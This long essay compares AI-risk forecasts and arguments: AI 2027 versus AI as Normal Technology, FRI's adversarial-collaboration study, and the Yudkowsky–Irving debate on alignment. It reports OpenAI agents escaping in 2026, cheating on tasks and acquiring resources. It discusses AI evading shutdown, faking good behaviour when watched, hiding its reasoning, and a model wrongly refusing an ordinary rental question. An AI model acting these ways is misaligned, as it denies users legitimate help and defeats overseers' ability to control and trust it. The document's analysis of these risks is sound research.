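In July 2025, participants from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November.

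Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, if it does. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.

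The table lists their main shared forecasts and how they stand in late 2026.

| Shared forecast | Date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Before 2029 | Holding |
| The world looks basically as it did in 2025, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Holding |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Failed for mathematics |
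| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Too early to judge |
| AI cannot work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Failing |
| AI speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | In doubt |

The benchmark forecast looks sound. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests the joint article names. The forecast about science failed with more than two years left to run, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The solution took 88 hours, which also counts against the forecast that AI could not work alone for long. The evidence on AI research is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

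*AI 2027* has done well on these points. In the story, AI doubles and then triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027, and Cotra put the speed-up at Anthropic at two to three times in October 2026. The scenario's leading company earns $35 billion in revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed annual revenue of $90 billion by July, so at least one of them was earning considerably more than $35 billion.

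None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about the effects of AI on society. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment so far. But this doesn't count against *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo said in the debate that he too expected the economy in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025. The two accounts predict very different economies only after AI has become much more capable.

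The policies they share have no dates, because the authors wanted measures that make sense on any timeline:

- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and don't let current systems control critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the companies are doing.
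- Help useful AI products to spread through the economy.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both sides think could be catastrophic.

Both sides say that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. This only requires giving it less than a 50% chance, so their forecasts can still differ widely. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely", since their medians were then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

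### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in AI as Normal Technology against treating the two views as ends of a spectrum. They wrote that the two represent "very different causal understandings of how technology will impact society", so anyone who combines parts of each may contradict themselves. They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. People who disagree only on speed would not describe their disagreement this way, because either side could be wrong by just a few years.

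Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons why the two sides fail to engage with each other's arguments. Kokotajlo's team keeps asking them for a scenario set in 2035 or 2045, but they think the future depends too much on human choices for one scenario to be informative. The two sides also disagree about the present. Believers in rapid change point to the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use, and that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users were using those models on a given day.

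Recursive self-improvement is central to *AI 2027* but not to *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, where a better technical design cannot remove them. For the same reason, it argues that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone doubt its view, just as a disappointing new model should not make anyone adopt it. However, a footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore matter more to the thesis than the main text implies.

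They also overstate how hard it is to mix the two views. In the same article, they say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can coherently accept one set without the other. A person might think AI will spread slowly through hospitals and law firms but still escape its developers' control. Christiano's current view is close to this. It is a kind of middle ground, but it differs from both accounts in its causes as well as its dates.

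Compromise is harder in policy. Restricting who can build powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in a few companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the main dangers if AI is a normal technology. Making powerful models widely available would spread that power, but might release something nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that help whichever view is right, such as transparency, and otherwise favour resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen developments.

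### How the views have changed

Kokotajlo has changed his dates repeatedly. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for strong AGI was 2028. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. In July 2025 the team pushed back its forecast for superhuman coders by a year and a half, and by November Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030. A year later he again thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

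Kokotajlo has kept the same sequence of events throughout, so his forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are a good example of forecasts that differ only on speed.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a new scenario that describes what the team thinks should happen rather than what it expects to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries verify each other's compliance and spend the extra decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

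Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book for 2027. In September 2026, despite the year's breakthroughs, Narayanan still disputed that automating tasks leads step by step to an intelligence explosion.

### A later future or a different one

In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo and Narayanan seemed to disagree about more than speed. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence so soon and didn't think it would transform the economy so fast. Narayanan agreed, but said that, on some definitions, he doubted superintelligence would ever exist. He added that if people keep using AI as a tool, its growing capabilities will in effect increase human intelligence.

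Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about the outcome partly because they disagree about the dates. Each one's outlook changes when he assumes the other's date. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another 15 years before superintelligence, because researchers would have more time to work on alignment and control. Narayanan said that if capabilities accelerated massively and research on control did not, "we're in a bad place".

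*AI 2040* suggests that the rest of the disagreement would remain. In that scenario the world gets its extra decade, but the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow growth in AI's influence to leave people with plenty of work, much of it directing and supervising AI. The two sides largely agree about what happens if strong AGI arrives soon and disagree about what happens if it is delayed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they differed only on speed.

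The comparison has limits. *AI 2040* is a plan in which a treaty causes the slowdown, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world's complexity to cause delays. They also decline to predict what comes after the period they describe, which leaves open whether their future eventually turns into Kokotajlo's.

Slow diffusion doesn't guarantee that people keep control. Firms could hand over a little more authority to AI each year, each fearing that its competitors will do so first, and after thirty years people might have no more control than in *AI 2027*. Narayanan answers that most firms would gain little from removing human oversight and would risk a great deal. If AI turns out to be far better than people at most work, firms will have much more to gain, and his argument will be weaker.

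In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in charge and not neglect other safety measures. Waiting could show whether the prediction is right, but people would still have to make the choice.

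In the debate, Kokotajlo and Narayanan each said when they would give up trying to influence events. Kokotajlo would probably retire once companies had built superintelligence and were using it to lobby the government. Narayanan would retire earlier, if national policy came to center on a race to AGI.

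## A structured collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* found no near-term question on which they strongly disagreed. FRI, which runs the LEAP surveys, had made a longer attempt in 2023 with a different group, paying 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI to spend two months finding out why. It measured how much the answer to each question they came up with would change their minds.

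### The 2022 tournament

The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They forecast in four stages: alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

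Months of argument did not bring the two groups together on AI.

| Median chance by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also thought extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases was more likely than the superforecasters did, but the two groups differed most on AI. Yet they often agreed about AI's near future. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a modest difference compared with the eightfold gap in their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI.

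Critics doubted that the participants had argued properly. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI designed its next study partly to test this.

### Two months of argument in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023. The team chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Most came through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the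 wider effective altruism movement. Because the team chose people who were far apart, the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive.

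The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
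| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic's estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the other group. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to take the risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

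The groups also disagreed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group put the chance at 32% and the sceptics at 1%, so they were not just arguing about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The sceptics did not find their own low numbers reassuring. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

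### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, almost all of which would resolve by 2030. The team chose 33 for participants to spend ten minutes each forecasting, and four for them to spend about an hour each on. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The team then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person can expect their risk estimate to change once the question resolves. A question scores high only if the person is unsure of the answer and the answer would affect their estimate.

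Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

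Alice therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving down by about 4. On average she moves 5.6 points, up or down.

The team uses a logarithmic version of this idea, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the person's current estimate, c the chance of the event, p₁ the estimate if it happens and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't, then

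value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as it moves further away. Using base-10 logarithms, Alice's score is

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

The most any question could score for Alice is 0.217, which it would reach if it told her for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Her question scores about 2% of that maximum, which would still rank it among the best questions for the worried group.

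The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic with the alias Eve who puts the risk at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that, by 2030, AI will be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach will have killed or injured at least a hundred people. Her estimate would stay at 3% if this happened, so it must also stay at 3% if it didn't. Both terms in the formula are therefore zero, and the question has no value for her.

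### The top cruxes in late 2026

The table lists the best questions that resolve by 2030, with their median value as a share of an oracle's.

| Event | Value to the group | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | | |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | Needs a new survey in 2030 |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | Needs a new panel |
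| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.03% | Open |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.04% | Partly met |
| The United States and China join an international body on AI safety standards | 0.03% | Open |
| **Worried group** | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | Looks unlikely |
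| Two major powers officially declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | Open |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | Closer to yes |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in theory | 1.51% | Open |

The five alignment researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano and Soares seem unlikely to halve their estimates, given Christiano's recent warnings and Soares's book with Yudkowsky, so all three of the others would have to halve theirs.

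Hacking that an AI starts on its own counts towards a yes on the question about power-seeking, and OpenAI's escaped agents did this in 2026. A yes also requires the developer to try to disable the system as a result. The same escapes make a yes on the METR question more likely, but that answer requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities under realistic conditions.

One lower-ranked crux was whether, by 2030, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. AI met the condition with the Navier–Stokes solution, more than three years before the deadline. But neither group had expected the result to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it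 didn't. The worried group's median was slightly lower if AI succeeded (20%) than if it didn't (about 24%).

If the groups had disagreed only about how fast AI would improve, this much faster progress should have moved the sceptics towards the worried group. Their forecasts suggest it would not. But people may be bad at predicting how they will change their minds. The worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates when governments began to act.

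AI's skill at forecasting was another weak crux. The worried group gave a 33% chance that AI would be more accurate than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030, and the sceptics gave 19%. The question had no value as a crux for the median sceptic, although the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. In July 2026 FRI reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. Dominus (2026) disputes this in *The copier line*, finding that no forecaster on the benchmark clearly beat the market prices that came with the questions. According to an FRI summary quoted by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

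Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the government would require developers to test AI before deployment. The answers would not have helped these participants agree about the danger, although people often argue about both questions.

The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. If an evaluator found the dangerous abilities, the gap between them would widen from about 23 points to 30, and if not, it would narrow to 19. On average it would shrink by about one point, because both think the evaluator is more likely not to find them. Most of the agreement they hoped for therefore depended on years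 passing without such abilities appearing, and the escapes of 2026 make that less likely.

Participants disagreed both about how likely some events were and about what they would mean. The worried group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

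### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Severe harm now meant that AI caused human extinction, at least halved the human population, or caused well-being to collapse, so that people rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The table's last two columns show each period's probability divided evenly among its decades.

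| Median chance of severe harm | Worried group | Sceptics | Worried, per decade | Sceptics, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% | | |

The sceptics' three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

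The long-range forecasts are the study's strongest support for the idea that experts differ only on speed. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its median for severe harm over a thousand years was only a third higher. The groups also gave nearly the same chance (88% and 90%) that "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive by 2100. One sceptic, James, described a path close to the worried group's but with later dates. He said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because he thought AGI would take longer to build, and would then need time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone.

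But the question changed in two ways at once, covering both a wider range of harms and a longer period. Forecasts of severe harm before 2100 separate the two changes, because they widen the range of harms without adding time. On that question the worried group's median is 4.6 times the sceptics', so most of the fall from 170 comes from counting milder harms. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 20 to 27 with the wider range of harms and falls to 10 only with the longer period. How much of the agreement comes from the longer period therefore depends partly on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

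The two groups also had different harms in mind.

| Median chance before 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a collapse in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The worried group's three extinction estimates add up to almost half of its 35% estimate for severe harm before 2100. The sceptics' add up to less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. Sceptics were twice as worried as the other group about people using AI to make life miserable. Two people could both put the risk of severe harm at 30%, one fearing that AI will kill everyone and the other that a government will use it to oppress its citizens, but they expect different events and would want different precautions.

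The timing of the harm also points to a difference in causes. The worried group placed nearly all of it in this century. On this view, humanity faces one dangerous transition and is fairly safe if it gets through. The sceptics thought the risk per decade would be about the same in the next century as in this one, and would continue at a lower level after that. A total like theirs doesn't require a transition, since a steady risk of 0.036% a year also adds up to 30% over a thousand years. But the medians don't show what each person expected. If every sceptic expected one dangerous transition but they disagreed about which century it would happen in, their combined answers could look just as flat.

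The clearest difference in path comes after powerful AI arrives. Participants estimated when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 said never. Since the sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, they thought people would remain in charge for another 350 years or more. They gave several reasons:

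- Many important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Physical abilities would take longer to develop than cognitive ones, and AI would need them to gain control of resources.
- AI might run out of useful training data.
- People might build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, against the worried group's 4%.

Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool or to merge gradually with humanity. These outcomes differ in more than speed from what the worried group expected.

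Dividing each group's chance of severe harm before 2100 by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the group thinks powerful AI would be: 40% for the worried group and 8% for the sceptics. If harm comes only after powerful AI, the worried group considers it about five times as dangerous as the sceptics do. Part of that difference could still be about timing, because any sceptics who expect powerful AI in the 2090s would see little time for it to cause harm before 2100.

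All these long-range figures deserve caution. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years, and many participants called their own forecasts speculative.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues examined whether the two sides misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The report's executive summary calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" seems fairer. One reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. People can also repeat an argument accurately without understanding why others find it convincing.

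The groups also expected different things by 2030, but the crux scores suggest that no single near-term question explains much of the gap. Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average 0.1%. The team didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, as they did in 2026, and a few weak cruxes might add up to a strong one.

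Different long-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Only one of these differences was about speed, namely how long AI would take to surpass people at everything that matters. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics argued that very few of the goals an AI might have require getting rid of people. The worried group replied that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to seize resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

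The remaining explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics relied on how often similar things have happened before and distrusted theories with many steps. The worried group thought past frequencies were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and trusted theoretical arguments more. One worried participant, Teshi, described the sceptics as assuming success by default and the worried group as assuming failure. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability is 3%, but if survival requires five such things to go right, the probability of extinction is 97%. Both calculations are correct, and people can't choose between them by learning a new fact about AI.

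The crux scores fit this explanation. The highest-scoring question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. It made no difference to the median sceptic whether alignment researchers became less worried. Each group presumably thought that people like them would change their minds only for good reasons.

Readers on the forum questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether the worried participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because otherwise they might be making an exception for AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The first reader accepted this, but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failure to persuade forecasters with a good record is a strong sign that the argument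 about AI is wrong too. The study can't settle whether the difference is one of worldview, because its participants argued only about AI.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In the subtitle, they changed "the potential and pitfalls of adversarial collaboration" to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

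### Whose forecasts were better?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
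| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad, the experts' figure was close to Christiano's in his bet with Yudkowsky.

This did not make the experts more accurate overall, because many of the 38 questions were about other subjects. The experts were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue.

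FRI then compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. We therefore can't use the overall accuracy scores to decide whether to believe the worried group or the sceptics. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more relevant, but four benchmarks are very few, and they measure how fast AI gained abilities rather than what it would do with them.

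More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

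## Yudkowsky and Irving on how hard alignment is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving are both very worried about AI, unlike FRI's participants, who disagreed about whether to worry. But they disagree about whether people could solve alignment in time. Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence.

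Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), they began by taking turns stating a belief that the other might reject. The listener held a hand near the floor for slight disagreement or high up for strong disagreement. Yudkowsky started by saying that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

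### Equally alarmed, for different reasons

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for Time, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause now. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, report that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They also want development to stop.

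Their reasons differ. Bensinger and colleagues think alignment could take several generations of researchers. They doubt even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, partly because few people can tell a working solution from a fatal one, and whoever runs the programme would have to identify those people first. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August that the leading companies' plans "could work", but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

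They also respond differently to uncertainty. Irving says his 50% is not precise and reflects how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. Bensinger and colleagues warn against assuming that good and bad outcomes are equally likely just because we don't know the details. They compare this to giving yourself even odds in a lottery because you will either win or lose. The comparison works if an AI's goals are close to a random draw from all possible goals. Developers are trying hard to shape those goals, so whether the comparison holds depends largely on how well training works.

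The numbers are a poor guide to how people differ. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving 10% once and more than 50% another time. He says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

### The argument for extreme difficulty

The case for expecting alignment to fail has four premises:

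1. Advanced AI will persistently pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give it the goals its developers intend.
3. Good behaviour in weaker systems may not carry over to superintelligence.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.

Two people who differ only modestly on each of the four premises can be far apart on whether all four are true. Someone who gives each premise a 97% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together about 90%. At 84% each the total is 50%, and at 56% each it is 10%.

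### Will advanced AI pursue goals?

Bensinger and colleagues say an AI has a goal if it keeps acting to bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it finds another plan when an opponent blocks the first. Long real-world projects need the same persistence, so companies train AIs for it. An AI with almost any goal is also more likely to achieve it if it has more resources, stays switched on and prevents people from changing its goal. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Irving accepts it and regards it as little more than planning, which means finding intermediate goals that serve a larger one.

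But Stockfish also illustrates the best objection. It plays to win, but it does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. AI might be persistent within each task and pursue nothing beyond it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has made a related argument, which the host of 80,000 Hours put to Irving. Developers train models mostly on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. Taking over the world is not a useful strategy in that time, so the models won't learn it.

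Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument" because an AI could write a multi-year plan within a week, then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. This shows that an AI trained on short tasks could carry out a long plan, but not that it would have any reason to. Irving concedes that it is unclear whether a model would choose to cause a disaster.

The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 are evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources. But an agent that cheats on a task is still trying to get a good result on that task, so the escapes don't show the agents had lasting aims of their own.

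### Does training instil the intended goals?

Alignment researchers distinguish between outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting that goal into the system. Bensinger and colleagues think inner alignment is the more basic problem. Training can only reward a model's behaviour, so if two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, developers can't be sure which one they have produced.

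Their main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting other things that used to serve this purpose, such as sweet and fatty food. Once technology gave us junk food, these desires began to harm our health. A superintelligence could similarly pursue something that went along with good behaviour in training but later stops doing so.

People who reject the analogy point out that evolution could only change genes, which built a brain that learned from its surroundings. Developers adjust the network directly, choose what it learns from and can start again if they dislike the result. Bensinger and colleagues agree that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but they think both arrive at the first simple solution that works well enough. Quintin Pope, a researcher who has long disputed MIRI's use of evolution, told the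 podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment has been "basically solved".

The strongest evidence against this premise is that current models mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want after much more reflection over what a typical person would want, though he finds it a close call.

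Yet Hubinger remains very worried about future models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He had expressed the same worry ten months earlier, in a text he first wrote for colleagues, which counts against some people's dismissal of his warning as fear marketing before the company went public. He and Pope agree that today's models are fairly well aligned, but disagree about how much we can infer from this about later ones.

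### Does good behaviour carry over?

Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level. Until then, people can usually understand what a model is doing and correct it. After that, they increasingly cannot, and all the evidence developers have comes from before the shift. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. That learning did not carry over when the team also trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

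The interviewer objected that a much more capable model would surely make this connection. Irving agreed that better models probably generalise better, but he thinks the companies rely on this too heavily. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's Fable models an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it refused because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. The model at least erred on the side of caution, which suggests clumsiness rather than bad aims.

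Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei sketched this dispute on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the behaviour would generalise. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current systems seem nice.

Yudkowsky also worries that a badly aligned AI will behave well until it no longer has to. Bensinger and colleagues compare testing such an AI to trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

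The strength of good behaviour as evidence of alignment therefore depends on how well a badly aligned model could fake it. Suppose a well-aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a badly aligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is well aligned by about five. If the badly aligned model can fake its way to a 90% pass rate, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.1. So Hubinger can be right about today's models even if the same tests would be almost useless on their successors.

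Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case for catastrophe lacks testable evidence. The complaint is fair if bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour never counts against the theory. But the theory does predict that over the next few years, models will deceive people more as they get better at it. Irving says that the latest and most capable generation of models conceals its thoughts increasingly often, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his Time essay. If the most capable models instead became steadily easier to read, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky.

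### Supervising systems that people cannot judge

Yudkowsky and Irving spent much of their discussion on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can no longer judge for themselves. Irving helped develop one approach, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. Its developers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that the systems learn that honest arguments win.

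According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate would solve outer alignment if researchers could also obtain good human input, solve a problem called obfuscated arguments and guarantee that the systems explore enough possible strategies in training. Continued training during use would then handle inner alignment well enough in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. Even if all of this worked, it would not cover the situation that worries Yudkowsky most, in which one mistake could be catastrophic.

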